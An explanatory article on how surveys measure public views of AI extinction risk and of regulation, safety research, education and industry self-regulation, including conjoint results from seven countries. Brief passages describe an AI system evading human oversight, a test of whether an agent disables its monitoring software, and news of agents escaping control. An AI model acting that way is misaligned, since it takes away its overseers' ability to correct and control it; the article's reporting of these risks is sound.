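# How the public ranks regulation, research, education and industry self-regulation as ways to reduce AI extinction risk

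## What are the four strategies, and how do surveys compare them?

AI extinction risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes the death of all humans. Surveys often group it with the risk that people survive but permanently lose control over their future. Since 2023, pollsters and academics have asked the public in several countries how real this danger is and what should be done about it. The four broad strategies are government regulation, scientific research, public education and self-regulation by the AI industry. Few surveys have asked about all four as responses to extinction risk in particular. Most cover AI in general, and many leave out research and education, so interpreting any figure requires checking which risk, options and population it covers.

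### The risk, and the sentence that brought it into polls

The review *Extinction of the human species* describes three ways in which AI might lead to a global catastrophe. People could use it to wage more destructive wars. It could advance other sciences, including biology, faster than anyone can understand or govern the results. Or developers could build an artificial general intelligence, a system with superhuman powers of reasoning and planning, and then lose control of it. Loss of control has the most direct link to extinction. Even without ill will, such a system might treat human oversight as an obstacle, evade it, and alter the Earth's environment for purposes that do not include human survival.

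On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that gave pollsters a ready-made question on this subject. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement was meant to "open up discussion" of dangers that people found hard to raise, according to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

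In July 2023, YouGov put the sentence word for word to 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, an American advocacy group, and 70% agreed. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in 2024. *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023), from the think tank Rethink Priorities, found that 59% of US adults agreed and 26% disagreed. When asked why, 36% of those who disagreed said other problems, often climate change, were more important, and 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

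The statement sets a goal without specifying how to reach it, so a pollster cannot tell which strategy a person who agrees with it prefers. That person may want a treaty, more funding for laboratories, or only for companies to take care.

### Four strategies with soft borders

Government regulation means binding rules for AI developers that public authorities set and enforce, nationally or internationally. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is an example. Industry self-regulation means that AI companies write rules and enforce them on themselves, alone or together. For example, leading developers work on common safety practices through an association called the Frontier Model Forum. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) lists both strategies among current approaches to governing AI.

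Scientific research here means safety research, which is work on making AI systems controllable and testing them for dangers. One example would be an experiment to find out whether an AI agent will switch off the software that monitors it. Public education means teaching people about AI and its risks through schools, training or information campaigns. A school course on how AI systems work and fail would be one example. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, tried a narrower form of education, a lesson of 10 to 15 minutes on unlikely disasters of any kind. Participants learned to multiply the chance of an event by the harm it would do, which shows why an unlikely danger can deserve priority.

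The strategies overlap in practice. If a government makes companies show that a model is safe before release, the companies have to do safety research to comply. Self-regulation can also become regulation if a government starts enforcing the same tests and disclosures that companies had promised voluntarily. *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a 2025 review of polling by Dreksler, Law and colleagues, cites a July 2023 Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans surveyed wanted Congress to turn AI companies' voluntary safety commitments into legal requirements.

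Co-regulation falls between government regulation and industry self-regulation. Companies draft or apply standards under the supervision of a public authority. If a survey offers only "government" or "industry" as answers, people who want co-regulation have to choose one of them.

The word "research" can mean either developing AI or studying how to make it safe. When Rethink Priorities reported support for "a pause on AI research", it meant a pause in developing AI. Vesely and Kim (2024), in *Survey evidence on public support for AI safety oversight*, asked people in Germany and Spain about oversight of "commercial artificial intelligence research", where research is the source of the danger. Someone who wants less research in this sense may well want more safety research, so a questionnaire that says only "research" would combine the two views.

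### Rating, choosing and ranking

A rating question measures support for each option separately, so a respondent can favour all of them. In a forced-choice question, the respondent must pick one. The questionnaire in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) includes a forced-choice question about who should manage the majority of risks from advanced AI: the companies developing it, national governments, or international treaties and organisations. Research and education are not options because the question is about who acts. In a ranking question, respondents put the whole list in order.

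A question's format can greatly change the result. Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans whether reducing the risk of human extinction, from any cause, should be the very highest priority of governments and society, and 62.7% agreed. When another 251 Americans ranked it among eight social issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Part of the gap may arise because some respondents, especially the less informed, tend to agree with whatever statement they read, as the Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* explains. The polls on the Center for AI Safety's statement are open to the same bias.

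Ratings and choices can differ widely even when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 100 people say which strategies for reducing AI extinction risk they support, and then name the one they want most.

| People (invented) | Strategies they support | The one they name |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | All four | Regulation |
| 20 | Regulation and safety research | Regulation |
| 20 | All four | Safety research |
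| 12 | Safety research and public education | Public education |
| 8 | Self-regulation | Self-regulation |

Public support for the four strategies looks different depending on whether people rate each one or choose their top priority. When people rate them, a majority supports every strategy: 92% support safety research, 80% regulation, 72% public education and 68% industry self-regulation. When they have to choose, 60% pick regulation, 20% safety research, 12% education and 8% self-regulation. Of every 68 people who support self-regulation, 60 want it in addition to a strategy they care about more.

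The number of options also affects how popular each one looks. If the list had offered national and international regulation separately, and the 60 who chose regulation had split evenly between them, each would have scored 30%, and regulation would have looked half as popular.

Real polls show a similar contrast, though they had different respondents and questions, and neither was about extinction. In an international survey of October 2022 that Dreksler and colleagues summarise, respondents judged possible regulators of AI separately, and support ranged only from 64% for the industry itself to 70% for co-regulation. When YouGov asked US voters in July 2023 to choose between government regulation and self-regulation, 57% chose government regulation, 18% chose self-regulation, and 26% were unsure.

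An open question lets people answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. After the 2008 US election, the Pew Research Center asked voters which issue had mattered most to them, both with and without a list. When given a list, 58% chose the economy. Without one, 35% named it and 43% gave an answer that was not on the list. Open answers about AI risk can therefore include strategies that researchers had not thought of, but someone has to sort the answers into categories, and a vague one such as "be careful" could fit several.

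### Conjoint experiments and marginal means

In a conjoint experiment, people compare whole proposals whose features vary at random. For instance, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed respondents in seven countries pairs of proposals that varied in purpose, in who would write the rules, and in whether the rules would be national or international. The researchers can infer from the proposals people favor whether they prefer governments to companies, without asking them directly.

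The surveys summarise respondents' choices with marginal means. A feature's marginal mean is the share of proposals containing that feature that respondents chose.

| Pair (invented) | Proposal A | Proposal B | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, national | Companies, national | A |
| 2 | Companies, international | Government, national | B |
| 3 | Government, international | Government, national | A |
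| 4 | Companies, national | Government, international | B |
| 5 | Companies, international | Government, national | A |
| 6 | Companies, international | Companies, national | A |

Government appears in six of the twelve proposals, and respondents chose four of those six, so its marginal mean is 4/6, or 67%. Companies also appear in six, of which respondents chose two, so their marginal mean is 33%. For the other feature, respondents chose four of the five international proposals (80%) and two of the seven national ones (29%). A marginal mean of 50% would mean that a feature makes no difference.

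In pairs 3 and 6, both proposals have the same author, so that author gets one win and one loss whatever people think of governments and companies. Such pairs pull the marginal mean towards 50%. Government won three of the four pairs where the authors differed, or 75%. In general, if a share *m* of pairs match on a feature and one version of it wins a share *w* of the rest, its marginal mean is 0.5 × *m* + *w* × (1 − *m*), provided both versions appear equally often. In Lundgren and Tallberg's design, each feature matched in about 43% of pairs, so a version that won 60% of the remaining contests would have a marginal mean of only about 56%. Modest gaps in conjoint results therefore correspond to somewhat larger gaps when the two versions compete directly.

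Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019) noted in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments* that most conjoint studies have reported differences from a baseline rather than marginal means. Here, that difference is 33 points for government over companies. They showed that comparing such differences between groups can mislead, because the choice of baseline can change the size and even the direction of the gap between groups. Marginal means avoid this problem, but they do not measure approval, since a respondent who dislikes both proposals still has to choose one. Lundgren and Tallberg therefore also had people rate each proposal.

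### Who answers, and how precise the figures are

A probability-based panel recruits members at random from the population, while an opt-in panel takes volunteers. According to the Pew Research Center, survey companies find these volunteers through advertisements and websites that offer rewards, or the volunteers enrol themselves. *Better Surveys Better Data* (APPAM, 2026) describes YouGov and Dynata as opt-in and AmeriSpeak and KnowledgePanel as probability-based. Opt-in panels are cheaper and more common in AI research. Dreksler and colleagues found that only 18% of the AI surveys they could classify used probability samples.

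Pollsters weight a sample to correct for differences between it and the population. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of a sample went to university but only 40% of the population did. Each graduate counts as 0.67 of a person (40/60) and everyone else as 1.5 (60/40). If 80% of graduates and 50% of the others favour a law, weighting lowers support from 68% to 62%. Weighting can only correct for differences that the pollster has measured. If people who volunteer for online surveys like technology more than other people with the same education, weighting by education won't remove that bias.

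How much this matters is disputed. The Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* (2023) describes a 2021 test with three panels of each type and 29,937 US adults. On 28 questions with a known true answer, the probability-based panels missed by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. No such benchmark exists for opinions about AI, so the size of the error there is unknown. Enns and Marshall (2026), who work for a firm that sells both kinds of survey, argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that random recruitment is no longer a reliable sign of accuracy.

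The margin of error expresses how much a result would vary if the pollster repeated the survey with fresh samples. For a simple random sample of *n* people and a result *p*, the usual formula at 95% confidence is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a result of 50%, the margin is about 3 points either way with 1,000 people and about 6 with a subgroup of 250, such as the supporters of one party. The formula assumes random selection, so a margin for an opt-in sample has to rely on modelling assumptions (Pew Research Center, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, 2018). The American Association for Public Opinion Research has accepted such margins since 2015, provided that pollsters explain the model (AAPOR, 2016). The margin doesn't account for slanted wording or a sponsor's influence.

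Weighting usually widens a poll's margin of error, because a few heavily weighted respondents can move the total. One web-panel poll by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) had 1,053 respondents, which gives a margin of 3 points under the simple formula. The published margin was 4.9 points, about the same as for a random sample of 400 people.

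## Do people think AI could cause extinction, and that the risk can be reduced?

Most people surveyed about human extinction give it some real chance of happening this century and think society could make it less likely, but few put it at the top of their concerns. The most detailed evidence comes from Coleman and colleagues, who asked about extinction from any cause. AI was only one of their examples, so their results describe how people think about extinction in general.

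### Extinction from any cause

The research consists of three surveys and two experiments. The surveys covered 185 Americans in July 2022, 143 people in China in February 2023 and 251 Americans in March 2024. The experiments, both in early 2023, had 1,000 and 568 American participants. The Americans came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and the Chinese participants came from a similar service, Lucid. Volunteer samples this small are better evidence of how people reason than of the exact views of people in either country.

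In each survey, between 66% and 70% of respondents said it would be bad if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. In the first two surveys, respondents also estimated, as percentages, the chance that extinction will happen in that time and how high that chance would have to be before preventing it should become the very highest priority of governments and society.

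| | United States (185 people) | China (143 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction | 5% | 15% |
| Mean estimate | 20.1% | 22.5% |
| Median chance required for top priority | 30% | 40% |
| Share whose required chance exceeded their own estimate | 71.4% | 64.3% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. With samples of this size, the difference between the American and Chinese estimates could be due to chance. The American median of 5% is close to the 6% that 80 specialists in extinction risk gave in an earlier survey. The public and the specialists seem to differ more about how high the risk must be before prevention becomes the top priority, since many specialists would set that level far below 30%.

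Of the 185 Americans, 62.7% agreed that reducing extinction risk should be the very highest priority. But 71.4% set the threshold for making it the highest priority above their own estimate of the risk, which implies that it should not be. At least 34% of respondents (62.7 + 71.4 − 100) must therefore have given both answers, contradicting themselves.

The 251 Americans surveyed in 2024 ranked extinction prevention sixth among eight issues, with an average position of 5.32. Healthcare came first with 2.63 and preventing car crashes last with 6.67. The spread of answers around the average (the standard deviation) was 2.73 for extinction and no more than 2.18 for any other issue. Random rankings would have given a spread of about 2.3, so answers on extinction must have bunched towards the two ends of the list, with some people putting it near the top and more putting it near the bottom.

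### Two attempts to raise its priority

In the experiment with 1,000 people, half first considered a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million and said how likely it would have to be to become society's top priority. Everyone then answered the same question about a risk that would kill all humans. Coleman and colleagues expected the comparison to make people recognize how much larger the second disaster is, and the median threshold did fall, from 20% to 9.5%.

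Thinking about the city did not detectably change participants' priorities. The researchers asked how to divide limited resources between extinction risks and five current issues, such as healthcare and homelessness, on a scale from −3 (strongly favour the current issue) to +3 (strongly favour reducing extinction risk). The group that had thought about the city averaged 0.64 and the other group 0.54, a difference that chance could easily produce.

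The other experiment tested the short lesson on multiplying the chance of an event by its harm. Most participants understood it, with 85.4% solving at least two of three practice problems. The researchers then told them to apply the method to the questions about extinction. The median threshold was 20% with the lesson and 22% without it, and the priority scores were almost identical, at −0.69 and −0.68. The lesson did lower estimates of the chance of extinction, with a median of 5% among people who took it and 12% among those who did not. As a result, more of the people who took the lesson thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

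Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but also that participants may not have known how to apply the lesson to extinction, or may already have reasoned that way. Their figures give some reason to doubt that priorities are fixed. The two comparison groups, which received neither the city question nor the lesson, came from the same website two months apart, yet one averaged 0.54 and the other −0.68. That gap is larger than any effect in the experiments. People in the first group had just imagined a risk that would kill everyone, which may have made extinction seem more pressing.

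### Who could reduce the risk, and who would

Of the 185 Americans, 92.4% said humanity could take actions that would at least slightly reduce the risk of extinction. The researchers asked 568 people a more demanding question, whether society could meaningfully reduce the risk this century, and 66.9% answered on the positive side of the scale. Someone can believe that society could reduce the risk and still doubt that anyone will identify the right action, or that it would be worth taking.

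In the 2024 survey, respondents rated how far different actors "could, if they wanted", take actions that would meaningfully reduce the risk. The scale ran from 1 (not at all) to 7 (to a large extent).

| Actor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Governments | 5.78 |
| For-profit companies | 4.87 |
| Social movements | 3.99 |
| Non-profit organisations | 3.90 |
| Influential individuals | 3.89 |
| Typical individual citizens | 3.04 |

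These ratings measure capacity to act rather than trust, because the words "if they wanted" exclude motives from the question. A person who believes that AI companies could prevent a disaster by halting their work, but never will, should still give them a high rating. In September 2026, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Second place for companies therefore does not show that people support self-regulation. Governments ranked first, but they also control nuclear weapons and run the response to pandemics, so their rank does not show that people want binding rules on AI.

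The low rating for citizens could affect how people rank public education. People who think individuals can do little about extinction may not expect much from teaching the public about it, unless they see education as a way to pressure governments.

### AI risk in the polls of 2023

Polls about AI became common in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. YouGov and Rethink Priorities asked US adults about extinction in the same month, and their figures ranged from 4% to 46%.

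| Answer (US adults, April 2023) | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | YouGov | 46% |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity (no deadline) | YouGov | 44% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| AI is at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
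| AI is the single most likely cause of extinction | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Much of the range arises because the questions set different deadlines. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in 300 years would be counted in the 44% but not in the 22%. The lowest figure comes from a question that made respondents choose one threat, and 42% chose nuclear war. Rethink Priorities also pointed out that "concerned" is ambiguous, because respondents may be saying how probable extinction is, how terrible it would be or how anxious they feel. To measure anxiety separately, its pollsters asked how much people worried in daily life about the negative effects of AI, and 72% said a little or not at all.

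In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the public would say zero.

The median for AI alone is also hard to reconcile with the 5% that Coleman and colleagues found among Americans for extinction from any cause. It was three times as high, yet AI cannot be more likely to end humanity than all causes combined. The samples and dates differ, but the more likely explanation is that few people have a settled number in mind, and that asking about one particular danger makes it seem more probable. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who answer in percentages may not understand what those percentages imply. The order of the threats is more consistent, with nuclear war well ahead of AI whether pollsters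 asked people to rate each threat or pick one.

### Naming AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, which tracks public awareness of AI extinction risk, asks respondents to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, without suggesting AI. It counts those who mention AI, robots or computers, but not those who mention only "technology". The share rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, according to the organisation's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" is short for existential risk).

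The surveys used 300 US adults from Prolific. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way on the latest figure, 34%, and about 7 points on the 10-point rise since December 2025. The rise is therefore probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger. The Observatory calls its method rough, notes that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and doubts that the 34% means much by itself. It also counts people as unaware if they leave AI off the list, even if they know the argument about AI well and reject it. Otto, who reported the figure for the Observatory when it was 24%, thought majority support for rules aimed specifically at extinction risk was still unlikely.

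Open questions generally give lower figures for AI than questions that mention it. In *British public perception of existential risks*, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain a similar open question and estimated that 9% of the public would name AI. When YouGov had asked Britons the year before to pick up to three threats from a list, about 17% chose AI. Climate change was more common in the open question, at 58% compared with 38% from the list. Elsey and Moss attribute such differences partly to the number of answers, since nearly all of their respondents gave three and YouGov's seem to have picked about two. But more answers per person should have raised AI's share too, so this doesn't explain why fewer people named AI in the open question.

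There are two possible reasons why people might pick AI from a list of causes of extinction but not name it unprompted. They may not think of AI on their own but find the danger plausible once a pollster mentions it. Or they may think of it but worry about looking silly, and seeing it listed would ease that worry. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities looked for this kind of embarrassment by asking people to guess what share of others thought AI extinction was at least moderately likely within 10 years. The average guess was 18%, twice the share who said so themselves. The gap might exist because people hide their own fears or because they overestimate other people's.

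The limit of three answers also matters, because someone who thinks AI is the fourth most likely cause of extinction will not list it but may well tell another pollster that it is a concern. This helps explain how 34% could name AI in the same year that Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

In an exception to the usual pattern, 16% of 1,128 US citizens picked AI from a list in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) in August 2025, fewer than the 24% who named it unprompted for the Observatory four months later. This may be because YouGov weights its sample, whereas the Observatory's respondents came from Prolific, where people are paid to spend time online and may use AI more than most. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used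 them. The Observatory's figures may therefore be too high for the country as a whole. The upward trend in them is more believable, provided that the kind of person who joins Prolific has not changed much since 2022.

### Rejection of AI doom in 2023, alarm in 2026

In March 2026 the news site PsyPost reported on a survey of 402 US residents by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano (Hedrih, 2026, *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research*). Most respondents disagreed with statements such as "I worry that AI is very bad" and "I worry that AI will take over the world". The researchers concluded that extreme negative attitudes to AI were not the norm.

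The polls looked very different six months later. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) reported that most Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI could destroy humanity. The 63% figure in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) apparently comes from the same poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds saw a moderate risk, a milder claim than the one in Landymore's title. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

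These polls coincided with an unusually public argument about the odds of extinction. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on keeping AI systems under control, publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and said the company still had no plan for controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Geoffrey Hinton had already given odds of 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk had given odds of up to 20%. Many readers saw Hubinger's post as a blunder, or as marketing by a company about to sell its shares to the public.

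Axios attributed the alarm to AI researchers and the public using such numbers differently. Among researchers, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for deep uncertainty about a new technology, but nobody would board an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. This explanation is plausible, though the number itself should not have been shocking. In June 2023, half of US adults gave AI at least a 15% chance of ending humanity by 2100, and most of them worried little. Many people probably learned only in 2026 that the builders of AI believed such figures too.

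The dates may partly explain the gap between the small study and the autumn polls. PsyPost reported the study in 2026, but Guingrich and Graziano collected the responses in June 2023. The wording of the questions may also contribute, since neither of the two statements mentions extinction, and the summary of Guingrich and Graziano's *P(doom) versus AI optimism* defines "p(doom)" as the probability that AI will take over the world. Half of the participants had also spent at least 10 minutes with a chatbot just before the survey, which may have influenced their answers.

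Two polls from June 2023 both recruited people from Prolific, so comparing them removes the effect of dates. Most of the 402 people in one poll rejected the statements about doom, while 59% of those in Rethink Priorities' poll agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. A person can answer no to "I worry that AI will take over the world" and yes to a statement about global priorities without changing their mind, because only the first is about worry. The difference in questions alone could therefore have produced opposite headlines in 2023.

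YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers to the same question at different times, which removes most of the effect of wording. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44%.

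The rise was also uneven. Among all US adults, concern about AI ending the human race fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% in a YouGov poll that November. By late 2024 it was 36% in a survey of 1,110 adults reported in MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. Early in 2026, YouGov found 41% concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, though the question did not name AI. General unease about AI had hardly changed by June, when Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* found 52% of adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, the same share as in 2023. Much of the increase in fear of extinction therefore probably came in the summer and autumn of 2026. News about AI agents escaping control, and the argument over Coxon's resignation that followed, may have contributed. Only an experiment that informed some people and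 not others could separate the effects of these events from those of everything else that happened that year.

Question wording affected even the autumn figures. If the whole country had become as concerned as liberals were in YouGov's September poll (61%), the national figure would still have been 12 points below Quinnipiac's. YouGov asked about AI causing the end of humanity, whereas Quinnipiac asked whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, which is a much weaker claim.

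Believing that extinction is likely is a stronger view than being concerned about it. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* reports that 27% of 3,008 registered US voters, surveyed between 29 May and 3 June 2026, said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. Only 6% of all voters surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which is about nine in ten of those who thought it likely. A list of two issues leaves little room for anything besides the cost of living or healthcare, and voters who leave AI off it may still want the government to act, so their answers don't necessarily show the indifference described in the magazine's headline.

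## Do people choose government control or control by companies?

When surveys ask whether governments or companies should set the rules for AI, more people choose governments, but the size of the lead depends heavily on the question. In an experiment in seven countries in December 2025, rules written by governments led rules written by companies by about 3 percentage points. In a US poll six months later, more than three times as many people chose the government as chose companies. In another US poll, the tech industry came first because voters who wanted a public authority in charge were split among three options.

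### The experiment in seven countries

Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment had 14,239 participants, with at least 2,000 each from Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. The survey company Dynata recruited them from its online panels and weighted each national sample by age, gender and education. Participants read pairs of proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal combined one option from every row of this table.

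| Feature | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Strengthen people's safety against AI harms | Strengthen technological innovation in AI |
| Author | Government authorities | Technology firms |
| Level | National | International |

Each participant compared nine pairs of proposals: three about AI in the workplace, three about policing and three about warfare. The topics came in random order, and each began with a short text on benefits and risks. For example, the workplace text covered higher productivity and lost jobs, and the warfare text covered weapons that can operate with little or no human oversight. For every pair, participants picked the proposal they preferred, then rated both on a scale from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support). Participants in the seven countries made 128,151 choices in total.

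The wording left the companies' role somewhat unclear. The introduction contrasted "public regulation by government authorities" with "private self-regulation by technology firms", but the pairs mentioned only the actors "developing the proposed regulation". Some participants may have chosen the companies' proposal because they pictured companies drafting rules for a public authority to enforce, which is co-regulation.

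Participants generally agreed that AI needs regulating. Before they saw any proposals, their average agreement with that statement was 5.28 on a seven-point scale, ranging from 4.77 in India to 5.59 in China.

### Purpose matters more than authorship

Each feature has only two options, so one option's marginal mean is above 50% and the other's is below it, each by half the gap between them. These results combine all seven countries.

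| Feature | Preferred option | Other option | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Safety, 56.3% | Innovation, 43.7% | 12.5 |
| Author | Government, 51.4% | Companies, 48.6% | 2.9 |
| Level | International, 51.5% | National, 48.5% | 2.9 |

All three gaps are too large to be chance in a sample of this size, but safety's lead over innovation is about four times government's lead over companies. Removing the pairs in which both proposals had the same author makes little difference. A government's proposal won about 52.5% of the time against one from companies, and a safety proposal won about 61% of the time against an innovation proposal.

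Lundgren and Tallberg add up the effects of the three features to predict the share of contests that each of the eight possible proposals would win.

| Author and level | Purpose: safety | Purpose: innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Government, international | 59% | 47% |
| Government, national | 56% | 44% |
| Companies, international | 56% | 44% |
| Companies, national | 53% | 41% |

The least popular safety proposal, in which companies write national rules, still has more support than the most popular innovation proposal, in which governments write international rules. People who cared most about keeping companies from writing their own rules would have ranked those two in the opposite order. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that government authorship may have mattered more when the purpose was safety, but only by 1 or 2 points.

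On average, people slightly supported the proposals whether governments or companies wrote the rules. All eight combinations have predicted average ratings above 4, the neutral midpoint, ranging from about 4.5 for companies writing national rules to promote innovation to about 4.8 for governments writing international rules to promote safety. Having government write the rules instead of companies raised a proposal's rating by only 0.07 points on the 7-point scale. People's choices between the two therefore mostly reflect a mild preference, not opposition to either.

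### Why government's lead is so small

Government had a much bigger lead when the question was more direct. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 49% of 1,690 US adults said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety. Only 15% said the companies should, although that answer included the argument that companies understand the technology better than regulators. The other 35% were unsure. Among those who took a side, 77% chose the government, whereas Lundgren and Tallberg's US respondents chose government proposals over company proposals about 52.5% of the time.

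One likely reason is that Lundgren and Tallberg told participants the purpose of each proposal. In an ordinary poll, someone who reads that companies will write the rules has to guess what the rules would be for, and may suspect that they would protect profits. Participants in the experiment had less to guess, since half of the companies' proposals had the stated aim of protecting people from harm. The 2.9-point gap is therefore the preference for government that remains when the purpose is the same. If people distrust companies only because they expect them to put innovation before safety, that distrust would affect the results for purpose but hardly change the gap between government and companies.

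The questions also describe different situations. Verasight's respondents had to imagine a dispute, presumably one in which a company wants to do something the government considers unsafe, and binding rules exist for such cases. Lundgren and Tallberg's participants chose who would draft a regulation, with no sign that the two sides disagreed. Someone can consistently want engineers to write a safety standard and an official to have the power to enforce it.

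Careless answers can make preferences look weaker than they are, because people who click at random push every marginal mean towards 50%. About 39% of participants failed a strict attention check, which told them to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. When Lundgren and Tallberg left these participants out, the preferences became only slightly stronger.

A proposal's position on the page influenced choices more than whether governments or companies wrote the rules. Participants chose the first proposal of a pair 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap of 11.6 points. This does not bias the comparison between governments and companies, because both appeared equally often in each position, but it suggests that many people held their preference lightly.

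The preference for government also emerged only after the first topic participants saw. Government's lead was about half a point in that topic, small enough to be chance, then about 4.5 points in the second and 3.5 in the third. The order of topics was random, so differences between the workplace, policing and warfare cannot explain the change. The preference for safety was steady throughout. Participants may have looked mainly at the purpose at first and started to weigh the author after seeing the same features a few times.

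### China supplies half of the gap

People's views of companies differ between the countries combined in the overall figures. In the next table, a positive number is the percentage-point lead of the first option in the column heading. An asterisk marks a gap that is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Government's marginal mean | Government over companies | Safety over innovation | International over national |
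|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 55.2% | 10.5 | 1.3* | −4.0 |
| Germany | 52.9% | 5.7 | 21.0 | 4.2 |
| United Kingdom | 52.6% | 5.2 | 22.2 | 3.4 |
| United States | 51.4% | 2.8 | 16.8 | 0.4* |
| India | 50.8% | 1.6* | 3.0* | 5.4 |
| Brazil | 48.7% | −2.6 | 9.3 | 4.6 |
| South Africa | 48.5% | −3.0* | 14.2 | 7.0 |

People in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States favour government control. Brazilians slightly favour control by companies, and people in India and South Africa have no clear preference. South Africans leaned towards companies about as much as Brazilians did, but the uncertainty around their figure is twice as large. Few South Africans with little schooling took part, so the weighting counts some of them as more than 16 people each, and a few unusual answers can change the national result.

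About half of the overall gap comes from China, which provided one in seven participants. Government's average lead in the other six countries is only about 1.6 points. The Chinese figure is also hard to compare with the rest. Lundgren and Tallberg class China as a closed autocracy, and people there may hesitate to vote against a proposal from the authorities, even in an anonymous survey.

Chinese participants wanted the government to write the rules but had little preference between rules that promoted safety and rules that promoted innovation. People who prefer government control therefore do not always want the government to restrain AI. For regulation to work as a strategy against extinction, people need to want both government control and rules that promote safety. They most clearly want both in Germany, the United Kingdom and, to a lesser degree, the United States.

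Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that Brazilians and South Africans are more open to private rules because people look for alternatives where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. They cite earlier research on foreign aid in Uganda as support. The explanation fits those two countries, but with only seven countries in the study, many other differences among the seven would explain the result equally well.

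The American results closely match a May poll of 1,002 registered voters by Fox News (2026). When asked what AI regulation should put first, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% chose promoting innovation. They were far more divided about who should be in charge. 54% gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility and 51% gave the federal government the same, a difference within the margin of error. They split 51% to 49% on working with other countries. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that US policy is out of step with what Americans want, and both sets of figures support this on the purpose of regulation. But Americans are too evenly divided over who should regulate AI and whether to work with other countries for any policy on those questions to be far from public opinion.

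### Workplace, policing and warfare

The preference for safety was almost the same in all three topics, but the preference for government was not.

| Topic | Government's marginal mean | Government over companies | Safety over innovation | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 50.3% | 0.6* | 12.1 | 2.2 |
| Policing | 52.3% | 4.6 | 11.8 | 1.6 |
| Warfare | 51.7% | 3.4 | 13.7 | 5.0 |

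For AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and company control. Brazilians and South Africans slightly preferred companies, though not for policing or warfare. Lundgren and Tallberg's explanation is that companies are the main users of AI at work, so people see the rules as more naturally a matter for companies.

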